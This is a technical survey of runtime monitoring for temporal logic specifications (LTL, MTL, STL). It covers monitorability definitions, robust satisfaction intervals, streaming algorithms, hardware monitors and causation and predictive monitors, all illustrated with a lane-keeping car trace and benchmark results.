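Without time bounds, "always eventually φ" and "eventually always φ" are both undecided after every finite prefix. If φ means that the car is in its lane, then no matter what the car has done or how long it has been observed, it might stay in its lane from now on, which would make both formulas true, or leave and never return, which would make both false.

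Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no finite continuation of it can lead to a verdict. A monitor can stop once it has received an ugly prefix. Other undecided prefixes can still lead to a verdict. For example, the verdict is undecided while the C++ program is initializing, but the next event may settle it.

### Two meanings of "monitorable"

Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. A verdict must always remain possible, but it need not ever arrive. They illustrate the difference with the formula

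((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p

Suppose p means that a car is in the left lane, q that it is in the right lane and r that it has parked. The formula requires the car to stay on the road until it parks, or to drive in the left lane forever. It has no ugly prefix, because a monitor without a verdict would reach one as soon as the car parked or left the road. But a car that drives in the right lane forever violates the formula, and the monitor can never report this because the car might still park. The monitor also can't report that the formula is satisfied when a car drives in the left lane forever.

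*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger definition of monitorability. A monitor must be sound, meaning that any verdict it reports is correct for every continuation of the observed run. It must also be complete for at least one of the two verdicts. Completeness for violation means that whenever an infinite run violates the formula, the monitor reports the violation after some finite part of the run. Completeness for satisfaction means that it does the same for runs that satisfy the formula. No sound monitor for the parking formula is complete for either verdict.

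The stronger definition implies the weaker one. If a monitor can detect every violation of a formula, then no prefix is ugly, because every undecided prefix has some continuation that violates the formula, and a finite part of that continuation is enough for a verdict.

For safety, the stronger definition is more useful because it gives a long series of "undecided" verdicts a clear meaning. If every violation is detectable, a run that stays undecided for ever satisfies the formula. Bauer and colleagues point out that this inference fails for their own example, where the left-lane driver and the right-lane driver produce the same endless series of "undecided" verdicts.

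### Counting negations

Amara and colleagues show how to recognize many monitorable formulas from their structure alone. Their result concerns metric temporal logic, the logic with time bounds that preceded STL. The test has three steps:

1. Rewrite the formula using only "not", "and" and "until", so that "always ψ" becomes ¬(true U ¬ψ).
2. Ignore every "until" with a bounded interval, and every "next".
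3. For each remaining "until", count the negations it lies under.

A monitor can detect every satisfaction if all the counts are even, and every violation if all are odd. It can detect both if no unbounded "until" remains.

An unbounded "until" under an even number of negations requires something to happen, and the monitor can report success once it has happened. Under an odd number, the formula requires something never to happen, and the monitor can report a violation if it does. Bounded operators don't affect which verdict is possible, because the monitor only has to wait for their intervals to end.

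Bounded response repeated for ever, G(a → F[0,b] c), becomes

¬( true U ( a ∧ ¬(true U[0,b] c) ) )

The inner "until" is bounded. The outer one lies under a single negation, so every violation is detectable, and the monitor can report it when the deadline of an unanswered trigger passes. The table applies the test to this and other formulas, with their verdicts at the end of the lane trace when evaluated at t = 2:

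| Formula | Unbounded "until" | Detectable | Lane trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,6] G[0,3) φ | none | both | satisfied at t = 10 |
| R(6,3)(φ) | none | both | violated at t = 7 |
| G ( ¬φ → F[0,3] φ ) | odd | violation | undecided |
| F[0,3] G φ | odd | violation | violated at t = 7 |
| G ( ¬φ → R(6,3)(φ) ) | odd | violation | violated at t = 7 |
| G ( ¬φ → R(6,2)(φ) ) | odd | violation | undecided |
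| F G[0,3) φ | even | satisfaction | satisfied at t = 10 |
| G F φ | one odd, one even | neither | undecided |
| F G φ | one odd, one even | neither | undecided |

No monitor can confirm the four formulas marked "odd". After any prefix that has not violated them, the car could still leave its lane and stay out, which would violate all four. A monitor can therefore report, at best, that "every departure ends in a lasting recovery" has not been violated so far.

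One remedy is to bound the outer operator too. If G covers one hour, a monitor can confirm G[0,3600](¬φ → R(6,3)(φ)) within 3,608 seconds, but the verdict applies only to departures in that hour. Thomsen and colleagues restrict their monitoring library to bounded intervals and consider a large enough bound adequate in practice.

The test gives no answer when some counts are even and others odd. Most such formulas in this section are unmonitorable in the stronger sense, but "always eventually φ, or not always eventually φ" also has mixed counts, and a monitor could report it as satisfied before the first sample. Nor does a bound on one operator make up for mixed counts elsewhere. Amara and colleagues give the example

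G ( c → F[2,5] ( b ∧ F c ) )

The formula requires a b between 2 and 5 time units after every c, and another c at some time after that b. If c occurs at time 1, b at time 4 and only b from then on, the run violates the formula, but no finite part of the run proves this because another c might still come. The formula is still monitorable under the definition that Grosen and colleagues use, which extends that of Bauer and colleagues to timed events. This is because extending any prefix with a c and then ten time units without a b guarantees a violation.

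A monitor that detects every violation may not detect each one at the first possible moment. To give every verdict as early as possible, a monitor would have to report "satisfied" before the first event whenever a formula is true on all runs, and no algorithm can recognize all such formulas in metric temporal logic. Amara and colleagues therefore allow a monitor to report later. Grosen and colleagues state that the earliest verdict is computable for metric interval temporal logic, which excludes single-point intervals.

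### From events to signals

These results are about sequences of time-stamped events, such as requests and grants, rather than signals. Amara and colleagues assume that time continues without limit. Otherwise, infinitely many events could fit into the first five seconds, and the monitor would never get past a five-second deadline.

A regularly sampled signal fits this setting if we treat each sample as an event whose label records which predicates are true. The sampling clock ensures that time keeps advancing, so the test applies unchanged to STL formulas on samples. The test does not account for relations between predicates. A monitor that treats d ≥ 1 and d ≥ 0 as unrelated labels, for example, considers continuations where the first is true and the second false. This can delay a verdict but can't make it wrong, because a verdict that is correct for all labels is also correct for the possible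 ones.

Regular samples also simplify two aspects of monitoring events:

- A monitor of events needs a separate clock, because a verdict can become certain when nothing happens. Grosen and colleagues consider the requirement that a occur within 10 time units and b not occur within 20. If a occurs at time 3 and c at time 7, the verdict is undecided at time 7 and "satisfied" at time 22, even if there have been no further events. For a sampled signal, each new sample shows that time has passed.
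- Events can come arbitrarily close together, so a monitor that checks for an answer between 2 and 5 seconds after each trigger may have to remember any number of triggers. With one sample per second, no more than five can be pending after each sample.

Amara and colleagues prove nothing directly about signals in continuous time, but part of the argument still works. If G ψ is violated and ψ is bounded, then ψ is false at some instant t, and the signal up to time t plus the horizon of ψ is enough to show it. This covers bounded response and the triggered recovery formula.

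### Degrees of violation

Robust linear temporal logic (rLTL) makes more formulas monitorable by replacing true and false with five truth values. For "always φ", they are:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1111 | φ always holds |
| 0111 | φ fails at some point but eventually holds for ever |
| 0011 | φ holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | φ holds at some point, but only finitely often |
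| 0000 | φ never holds |

The four digits are the truth values of G φ, F G φ, G F φ and F φ. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) give each digit a separate verdict of 1 (true), 0 (false) or ? (undecided). Their example is a drone that should always fly stably but takes off in bad weather. The monitor first reports 0??? because "always stable" is already violated, and an ordinary monitor would stop there. When the drone steadies, the report changes to 0??1, which records that it has been stable at least once.

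They call an rLTL formula monitorable if no prefix leaves all four digits undecided forever. Of 97 benchmark formulas used by Bauer and colleagues, 43 were not monitorable under the ordinary semantics, but all 97 were in rLTL. For 76 of them, the new monitor could also distinguish more cases than the old one. The rLTL monitors were only slightly larger, with at most eight states compared with at most six for the ordinary monitors.

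The gain is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because a formula counts as monitorable if even one digit can be settled. "Always eventually φ" is monitorable in rLTL only because its last digit becomes 1 once φ has held. A finite observation still cannot settle whether φ will keep recurring. On the lane trace, the monitor of "always φ" reports ???1 at t = 0 and 0??1 from t = 2 on. The two middle digits, which are about lasting and repeated recovery, are never settled, so a car that returned for good at t = 8 would get the same report as one that never returned.

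Monitorability in rLTL also depends on how a requirement is phrased. Mascle and colleagues show that "always eventually φ" is monitorable but its negation is not. Their version of rLTL has no time bounds, so it cannot express a six-second deadline. It is useful for recording that a system that broke a rule at the start has since complied at least once, but it does not replace R or a bounded hold.

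### Formulas about the past

If a formula refers only to the past, a monitor can evaluate it immediately at each sample, because it already has every value it needs. Past-time operators mirror the usual future-time ones. "Once", O[a,b] ψ, is true at t if ψ held at some instant between t − b and t − a. "Historically", H[a,b] ψ, is true at t if ψ held at every instant in that interval.

Any STL formula with bounded intervals has a past-time translation, as *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) notes. For the stabilization formula, F[0,6] G[0,3) φ at t has the same truth value as O[0,6] H[0,3) φ at t + 8. On the lane trace, the past-time formula is true at t = 10 because the car was inside at t = 8, 9 and 10. A monitor that uses this translation always waits for the full horizon, so it can be slower than one that reports early. For example, the verdict for R(6,3)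 at t = 2 would come at t = 10 instead of t = 7.

Writing the past-time formulas directly avoids the delay. Let "return" mean that φ holds now and did not hold at the previous sample. A violation of G(¬φ → R(α,β)(φ)) then sets off one of two alarms:

- H[0,α] ¬φ means that the car has been outside for too long.
- ¬φ ∧ O[1,β−1] return, for β of at least 2, means that the car is outside again too soon after coming back.

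With α = 6 and β = 3, the first alarm never goes off on the lane trace. The second goes off only at t = 7, when the violation first becomes certain, two seconds after the return at t = 5.

Putting "always" in front of a past-time formula makes its truth depend on the future again. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) build a monitor for such formulas with three verdicts: already violated, true so far but still open to violation, and impossible to violate from now on. The monitor can never give the third verdict for the lane-keeping alarms, because the car could always leave its lane again.

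Past-time formulas also need care at the start of a recording, because their intervals extend back before the first sample. If the car is outside its lane at t = 0, H[0,6] ¬φ is already true after one sample. The first alarm should therefore stay off until t = 6, when the recording contains all seven samples in the interval.

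## Computing verdicts while the signal arrives

A formula about the past has an exact robustness value at every sample. The monitor of Chalupa and colleagues accepts only such formulas, and its output at t depends only on the signal from t − h to t, where h is how far back the formula extends. A formula about the future has only a range of possible values until enough of the signal has arrived. Computing this range takes more work, and once a formula has failed, the result may not reflect later events.

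### The robust satisfaction interval

Deshmukh and colleagues define the robust satisfaction interval as the range between the lowest and the highest robustness that any continuation of the signal could produce. To compute it, they run the usual recursion for robustness with intervals in place of single numbers:

- A predicate at an instant already seen has a single value. At an unseen instant, it has the full range that the predicate can take.
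- "Not" turns [l, u] into [−u, −l].
- "And" and "always" take the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the two maxima instead.
- "Until" combines minima and maxima as in ordinary robustness.

The formula is satisfied as soon as the lower end is positive, and violated as soon as the upper end is negative.

Suppose the lane and the road limit d to values between −2 and 1. The table shows the intervals for two formulas evaluated at t = 2 on the lane trace:

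| Latest sample | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,3] φ | [−0.2, 1] | [−0.2, 1] | [−0.1, 1] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R(6,3)(φ) | [−2, 0.2] | [−2, 0.2] | [−0.5, 0.1] | [−0.5, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.1] | −0.1 |

For F[0,3] φ, the lower end of the interval is the best value so far, because the car might stay far outside from then on. The upper end is 1, because the car might still get as far inside as the lane allows. At t = 5 the last sample in the window arrives and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.3. The interval for the recovery formula shrinks to −0.1 at t = 7, when the car's first return ends too soon.

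The assumed range [−2, 1] can affect the verdict. With it, a monitor would report F[0,3] d ≥ 1.2 as violated before the first sample, because d − 1.2 can never exceed −0.2. If the lane widens and d reaches 1.5, the report is wrong. An engineer who doesn't know the range can use infinite bounds. The first interval for F[0,3] φ is then [−0.2, ∞), which is less informative but can't cause a wrong verdict.

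When the same predicate occurs twice in a formula, the recursion can return an interval wider than the range of possible values, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it produces exactly that range. For example, the robustness of "φ or ¬φ" is the absolute value of d, which lies between 0 and 2, but the recursion returns [−1, 2] for an unseen sample because it treats the two halves as independent. The computed interval always contains the true range, so this error can delay a verdict but not reverse it.

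### A list for every part of the formula

Recomputing all the intervals at each sample would repeat most of the work and require the whole signal in memory. Deshmukh and colleagues instead represent the formula as a tree, with the whole formula at the root and the predicates at the leaves. Each node has a list of intervals, with one entry for each instant at which the rest of the formula needs that node's value. For the response formula G[0,9] ( ¬φ → F[0,3] φ ), the lists cover these instants:

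| Part of the formula | Instants in its list |
|---|---|
| the whole formula | 0 |
| ¬φ → F[0,3] φ | 0 to 9 |
| ¬φ, the trigger | 0 to 9 |
| F[0,3] φ | 0 to 9 |
| φ inside F[0,3] φ | 0 to 12 |

The algorithm enters each new sample only at the leaves that need it. For example, the sample at t = 11 is needed for the response but not for the trigger. The algorithm then works upwards, updating a node only if a list below it has changed.

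When the sample at t = 5 arrives, it changes four entries in the list for F[0,3] φ:

| Entry for t = | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the sample | 0.6 | 0.4 | [−0.1, 1] | [−0.1, 1] | [−0.1, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| after the sample | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | [0.3, 1] | [0.3, 1] | [0.3, 1] |

The upper end of the interval for the whole formula then falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The lower end stays at −2 until t = 9, because the car could still leave its lane for good and miss a deadline. At t = 9, three seconds before the horizon, the car is in its lane and can no longer miss a deadline, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0.3.

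### The sliding maximum

"Eventually" needs the maximum of a window that moves forward by one sample at a time, and "always" needs the minimum. Searching the whole window each time is slow if the window is long. Deshmukh and colleagues use a faster method from Lemire, in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*. For a maximum, it keeps a short queue of candidates, ordered from largest to smallest, and processes each new sample in four steps:

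1. Remove every candidate at the back that is no larger than the new value. These candidates are older, so they will leave the window first and can never be its maximum again.
2. Add the new value at the back.
3. Remove the candidate at the front if it is now too old for the window.
4. Report the candidate at the front as the maximum.

Here is the queue for F[0,3] φ, whose window contains four samples:

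| New sample | Removed as no larger | Removed as too old | Candidates left | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 at t = 3 | none | none | 0.6, 0.4, −0.2, −0.5 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 at t = 4 | −0.5, −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 at t = 5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 at t = 6 | 0.3 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 at t = 7 | none | none | 0.5, −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 at t = 8 | −0.1 | none | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 |

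Each maximum is the robustness of F[0,3] φ three seconds earlier. Every sample joins the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the window. Lemire proves that a combined version finds both the maximum and the minimum with at most three comparisons per sample on average. Searching a 1,000-sample window directly for both takes 1,998 comparisons. For intervals, Deshmukh and colleagues keep one queue for the lower ends and another for the upper ends.

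### Stopping simulations early

Deshmukh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Toyota, wanted to stop a simulation as soon as its verdict was certain. They tested the method on a model of a diesel engine's air system that took five seconds to simulate one second of operation. One requirement limited how far a signal could overshoot. Another was a bounded response, in which a signal that exceeded one threshold had to fall below another within a set time. They ran 1,000 simulations for each choice of limits:

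| Requirement | Stopped early | Full simulations | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| overshoot, first limits | 801 | 33.4 h | 26.2 h |
| overshoot, second limits | 239 | 33.4 h | 30.6 h |
| overshoot, third limits | 0 | 33.4 h | 33.4 h |
| response, first limits | 595 | 33.4 h | 27.0 h |
| response, second limits | 417 | 33.4 h | 30.6 h |

The third set of overshoot limits was chosen so that no run could end early, to measure how much time monitoring itself adds. Monitoring added only about 0.2% to the total time.

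They also tested the method on CPSGrader, which grades students' robot controllers in an online course. One of its formulas detects a robot that keeps pressing against an obstacle:

F[0,60] G[0,5] ( right bumper pressed ∨ left bumper pressed )

This formula has the same form as the stabilization requirement, but here a true verdict means the controller is faulty. The monitor stopped 468 of 1,775 simulations early and cut simulation time from 296 to 240 minutes. Its own computation took 268 seconds, compared with about 12,000 seconds for a version that recomputed everything at each step.

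The paper reports savings of 10–20% of simulation time in a majority of experiments, but only six of its fourteen series of runs saved at least 10%. The largest saving was about 24%. For one CPSGrader formula, the monitor saved 6 minutes of simulation but needed about 25 minutes of computation. Early stopping helps most when simulation is slow and many runs fail soon after they start.

### Costs in current tools

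MSTLO, the library by Thomsen and colleagues, can compute intervals, but it also has cheaper modes. In its delayed mode, it waits for the full horizon and then returns a single robustness value. In its early true-or-false mode, it reports a verdict as soon as one follows from the samples so far, without a margin. Thomsen and colleagues measured all of these on 20,000 samples of a slowing sine wave, taken once per second, and compared them with RTAMT, a Python library for monitoring STL. The table gives the average time per sample in microseconds:

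| Formula | MSTLO, delayed value | MSTLO, early true or false | MSTLO, interval | RTAMT, delayed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 < x < 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 3.10 |
| G[0,1000] ( x > 0.5 → F[0,100] x < 0 ) | 0.287 | 0.268 | 469 | 4.76 |
| (x < 0.5) U[0,1000] (x < 0) | 4.39 | 1.12 | 2,730 | 218 |

For the nested response in the middle row, intervals require about 1,600 times as much computation as delayed values. A delayed monitor completes one evaluation per sample and never changes it, whereas an interval monitor has to revise the evaluations that are still open, as with the four entries that changed at t = 5. The nested response has a horizon of 1,100 seconds, so about 1,100 evaluations are open at any time.

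Lemire's method also helps less with intervals. With single numbers, 0.3 replaces −0.1 as a candidate for the maximum. But if the candidates are [−0.1, 1] and [0.3, 1], either could be larger, so a monitor that compares whole intervals has to keep both. Thomsen and colleagues report that MSTLO therefore often searches the entire list. They found that the time per sample grows in proportion to the window length for "always" and to its square for "until".

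At 469 microseconds per sample, a monitor could process about 2,100 samples per second, but faster sampling puts more samples in each window. If the same signal were sampled 100 times per second and processing time grew only in proportion to the number of samples in the window, each sample would take about 47 milliseconds to process, but a new one would arrive every 10. The true-or-false mode avoids this problem and is enough if an engineer needs only an early alarm. Intervals are worth the extra computation if someone will use the margin before the verdict is final.

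The comparison with RTAMT reflects differences in both method and programming language. MSTLO is written in Rust, a fast compiled language. When called from Python, it was 10 to 13 times as fast as RTAMT's monitor for regular samples on most of the formulas, and about 50 times as fast on the "until" formula. Thomsen and colleagues note that RTAMT's heavier use of Python probably explains part of the gap. RTAMT's monitor for irregular samples does use a sliding maximum but doesn't support "until".

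Breach, a MATLAB toolbox mainly for testing models, can also compute intervals, but only for a formula evaluated from one fixed instant. According to Thomsen and colleagues, Breach reprocesses the whole signal received so far at every step. This approach suits a simulation of known length better than a machine that runs for months.

### What memory depends on

The horizon divided by the time between samples limits how many entries each list can need, but the number kept also depends on the type of value and on the signal. For the nested response, MSTLO kept an average of 105 entries for delayed robustness, 1,111 for intervals and 3 for true-or-false verdicts. The last number is small because the queue runs from largest to smallest and drops equal values, so it can contain at most one "true" followed by one "false". When the formula needs a maximum, a numerical queue is longest while the signal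 keeps falling, because no new sample removes an old one. MSTLO does not drop entries this way for "until", and every mode kept about 1,950 of them.

Deshmukh and colleagues show that some formulas without time bounds need very little memory. A monitor can track "always φ" by storing only the smallest value so far, and it can track "always eventually φ" without storing anything, because the result is the latest value of d. But this second result treats the signal as ending at the current sample. If the signal continues, the robust satisfaction interval remains [−2, 1]. Thomsen and colleagues exclude unbounded operators partly for this reason.

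### The incubator

Thomsen and colleagues used a delayed monitor for their simulated incubator. The formula that opening the lid violated was

G[0,30] ( T ≤ minimum → F[0,360] T ≥ minimum )

A second formula limits the time above the maximum in the same way.

The outer "always" covers only thirty seconds, but MSTLO evaluates the formula again at every sample, so the monitor can run for as long as the incubator does. The formula's horizon is 390 seconds. If the temperature first falls to the minimum at time s, the evaluation that began at s − 30 includes that instant, and its result is due at s + 360, which is the deadline. The outer window therefore doesn't delay the alarm. The monitor took about 0.33 microseconds per sample and stored at most 79 entries, and its estimated memory use levelled off after a short initial phase.

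### Monitors in hardware

Some systems produce events too quickly for software to check. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, designed a circuit that can sit on the same chip as a processor and check a metric temporal logic formula with bounded intervals at every clock cycle. Earlier designs often used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, but those designs run more slowly and take longer to change. The new circuit stays fixed, and a short sequence of instructions sets which formula it checks, so engineers can change the formula after the system is in use.

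Every operator has a queue in which each entry is "true", "false" or "maybe". For F[0,3] φ, the circuit works as follows:

- Each new sample adds a "maybe" for its own instant.
- If φ holds, every "maybe" up to three samples old becomes "true".
- If φ does not hold, a "maybe" exactly three samples old becomes "false".

When the car returns at t = 5 on the lane trace, the entries for t = 2, 3 and 4 all change from "maybe" to true. If the car had still been outside then, only the entry for t = 2 would have become false, because its deadline had passed.

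A circuit for formulas with up to 16 propositions and 16 operators occupies 0.55 square millimetres and runs at 1.25 gigahertz, processing up to 1.25 billion events per second. These figures come from the circuit design rather than a manufactured chip. Each interval can span at most 256 steps, or about 0.2 microseconds at full speed, which suits checks on a processor's instructions. A six-second deadline for a car fits at one sample per second, but at 100 samples per second it takes 600 steps and exceeds the limit. The circuit does not compute robustness, and another component must convert measurements such as d into true-or-false inputs.

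### How one violation hides the next

As samples arrive, the lower end of a robust satisfaction interval can only rise and the upper end can only fall, because each sample rules out some continuations. This makes the interval much less useful after a violation. For "always φ over [0,12]", the upper end falls to −0.2 at t = 2 and to −0.5 at t = 3, then stays there, so the monitor doesn't show the car's return at t = 5 or its second departure at t = 7.

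*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem information masking. It distinguishes violation masking, in which the first violation hides later ones, from evolution masking, in which the output doesn't reflect whether the signal is getting better or worse. Masking can also affect a system that has not yet failed. If a car comes within 0.1 metres of the line and then moves back to the centre, the upper end stays at 0.1. A driver-warning system based on this number would keep showing a near miss.

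The monitor's output is correct in all these cases, since "always φ" is false for the whole drive once the car has left its lane. But an engineer who keeps the system running after a violation needs to know what happens next.

### Restarting the monitor

Arcaini, Zhang and Xie, in *Online Reset for Signal Temporal Logic Monitoring*, detect the end of a violation episode and move the start of the evaluation past it. The table shows what happens if "always φ" restarts each time the car comes back into its lane, at t = 5 and t = 8:

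| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| upper end | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| upper end with restarts | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

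Both departures are now visible. Arcaini and colleagues report that, in their experiments on two simulated systems, the restarted monitor found every violation episode with negligible overhead. Between restarts, however, the upper end still can't rise. It stays at −0.5 at t = 4, although the car is only 0.1 metres outside, and at 0.2 from t = 9 on, although the car moves further inside.

### Asking which samples cause the violation

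Zhang and colleagues ask whether the current sample contributes to the violation, rather than whether the formula can still be true. They start with the violation epoch, which contains the failed predicates responsible for the violation and the instants at which they failed. For "always φ" on the lane trace, the epoch grows to contain φ at t = 2, 3, 4 and 7. For a violated "eventually", it contains every instant in the window, since a success at any of them would have satisfied the formula. For "not", the monitor collects the reasons the inner formula is true.

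The Boolean causation monitor checks whether the current instant belongs to the epoch and reports a violation cause, a satisfaction cause or "irrelevant". For "always φ", it reports a violation cause at t = 2, 3, 4 and 7 and "irrelevant" at the other samples, so its output shows both departures and both returns.

Their quantitative causation monitor adds a margin, the violation causation distance. It measures how far the current sample is from causing a violation, and a negative value means that it does cause one. The main rules are:

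- A predicate evaluated at the current instant has its ordinary margin. At any other instant, it has its largest possible value, because the current sample cannot make it fail there.
- "And" and "always" take the minimum over their parts.
- "Or" and "eventually" also take a minimum, but the result can be negative only if every alternative has failed too.

A matching satisfaction causation distance measures how far the current sample is from making the formula true. Negating the formula swaps the two distances and reverses their signs.

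For "always φ", the violation causation distance is simply d, so the monitor adds nothing to a plot of the signal. A formula with a deadline is more informative. With a deadline of two seconds, G[0,10] F[0,2] φ fails on the lane trace because the car is outside for three samples in a row:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
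| upper end | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| causation distance | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The distance is negative only at t = 4, when the deadline passes, and becomes positive again once the car is back. The short departure at t = 7 doesn't make it negative because the car returns in time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper end of the ordinary interval is always the smallest causation distance so far, so their monitor loses no information. In this example, the distance from t = 2 on is also the largest d among the last three samples, which is what a monitor of the past-time formula O[0,2] φ would return.

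### Experiments with causation monitors

Zhang and colleagues compared four monitors on simulations of a Toyota fuel controller and an automatic transmission, using ten randomly generated runs for each requirement. In one run, the air-to-fuel ratio moved too far from its target shortly after 15 seconds, recovered at about 17 seconds and then violated the limit four more times. The ordinary interval monitor showed only the first violation. The restarted monitor and both causation monitors showed all of them, but only the quantitative causation monitor also tracked their severity.

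The average monitoring times were, in milliseconds per run:

| Requirement | Interval | With restarts | Boolean causation | Quantitative causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuel ratio always near its target | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
| fuel ratio never off target for over 1.5 s | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| fuel ratio back on target within 2 s of a deviation | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| engine speed low within 3 s of high road speed | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

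Simulation and monitoring together took about one second per run, so the overhead was small in every case. The quantitative monitor took 2 to 3% longer than the interval monitor on the two requirements without a trigger, but almost twice as long on the two triggered responses. The Boolean monitor was usually slower because it had to collect the epochs, and its running time varied widely. It took 253 milliseconds on one transmission run, while the quantitative monitor took about 31 milliseconds on every run. A predictable running time makes it easier to guarantee that a monitor will keep up with the signal.

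In *Causality Monitoring for MIMOS*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues later added a causation monitor to MIMOS, a framework for real-time software that developers can update without compromising its critical safety properties. The monitor shows how much each new part of a trace contributes to a violation.

### Judging each recovery separately

The recovery formula depends on "until", but none of the four requirements in the experiments uses it. If we apply the causation definitions to G[0,7] ( ¬φ → R(6,3)(φ) ) on the lane trace, the Boolean monitor reports a violation cause at t = 7, when the car leaves its lane too soon after returning. Strangely, it also reports one at t = 8 and t = 9, when the car is back inside.

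This happens because the recovery formula requires the car to stay outside until a lasting return begins. For the violated evaluation that began at t = 3, that return had to start by t = 9. A return starting at t = 9 would require the car to be outside at t = 8, so being inside at t = 8 is another reason the formula fails. The evaluation that began at t = 4 adds t = 9 in the same way. These reports follow from the definitions, but an operator would probably mistake them for new violations.

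For recovery requirements, evaluating the formula again at each departure gives a clearer result:

| Departure | R(6,3)(φ) | Verdict available |
|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | false | t = 7 |
| t = 7 | true | t = 10 |

The first recovery failed and the second succeeded, and neither verdict affects the other. A restarted "always φ" would show both departures from φ but would not distinguish the failed recovery from the successful one.

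This monitor needs only two counters for its two past-time alarms, "outside for too long" and "outside again too soon". One counts how many samples in a row the car has been outside, and the other counts the samples since its last return. The memory they need stays practically the same however large α and β are. The monitor should also record the lowest d in each departure, which on the lane trace is −0.5 for the first and −0.1 for the second.

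## Predicting a violation before it happens

The monitor with two counters reports a failed recovery as soon as the failure is certain, but by then it may be too late to act. A monitor of "always φ" reports a violation only after the car has crossed the line. Both report this late because they cover every possible continuation of the signal, including one in which a car 2 metres outside its lane is back inside at the next sample. Predictive monitors cover fewer continuations. Some use a model of the dynamics to exclude those the system cannot produce, and others use earlier runs to estimate which are likely.

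### Ruling out impossible continuations

Suppose d can rise by at most 0.4 metres and fall by at most 0.6 metres each second:

d(k+1) = d(k) + u(k), with u(k) between −0.6 and 0.4

The lane trace stays within these limits. At t = 2 the car leaves its lane, and F[0,2] φ requires it to be back by t = 4. It can return in time only if d is at least −0.8 at t = 2 and, if it is still outside at t = 3, at least −0.4 then.

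| Latest sample | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| lowest d that allows a return by t = 4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| robust satisfaction interval | [−0.2, 1] | [−0.2, 1] | −0.1 |
| verdict with the model | undecided | violated | violated |

The model gives the verdict at t = 3, one second before the deadline. The robust satisfaction interval still reaches 1 because it accounts for the range of d but not for how fast d can change.

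A model that includes sideways speed can give a warning while the car is still inside its lane. Suppose the car is 0.4 metres from the line, drifts towards it at 1 metre per second, and can reduce this speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. It needs 0.5 metres to stop drifting, so it will cross the line.

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Model Information*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For each instant they compute the feasible set, which contains every state from which some sequence of control inputs satisfies the rest of the formula. They start at the last instant and work backwards:

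- For "always", the condition must hold now, and some input must lead into the next feasible set.
- For "eventually", either the condition holds now and the remaining parts of the formula are still achievable, or some input leads into the next feasible set. At the deadline, only the former is enough.
- "Until" works like "eventually", except that its first condition must hold during the wait.

All this happens before the system starts. During operation, the monitor only tracks which parts of the formula are complete and checks whether the current state is in the right set.

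In one example, the state follows the rule x(k+1) = 0.2x(k)² + 0.16x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1, and x must stay between 0 and 1 from instant 12 to instant 15. At instant 11, setting u to −1 lowers the next value of x the most, but that value will be 1 or less only if x is currently at most about 2.79. In the example run, x is above that limit, so the monitor reports a violation while an ordinary monitor's verdict is still inconclusive.

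Yu, Dong and colleagues apply the method to a heated room in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022). The room must reach 20 to 25 °C within 8 minutes and stay in that range from minute 10 to minute 15. By their equations, a room below about 10.5 °C at minute 4 cannot reach 20 °C in time, even at full heat. In one run, the room is colder than this, so the monitor reports a violation four minutes before the deadline. In another run, the monitor confirms success at minute 14, because a room between about 21.3 and 24 °C at that point stays in range for the last minute whatever the heater does.

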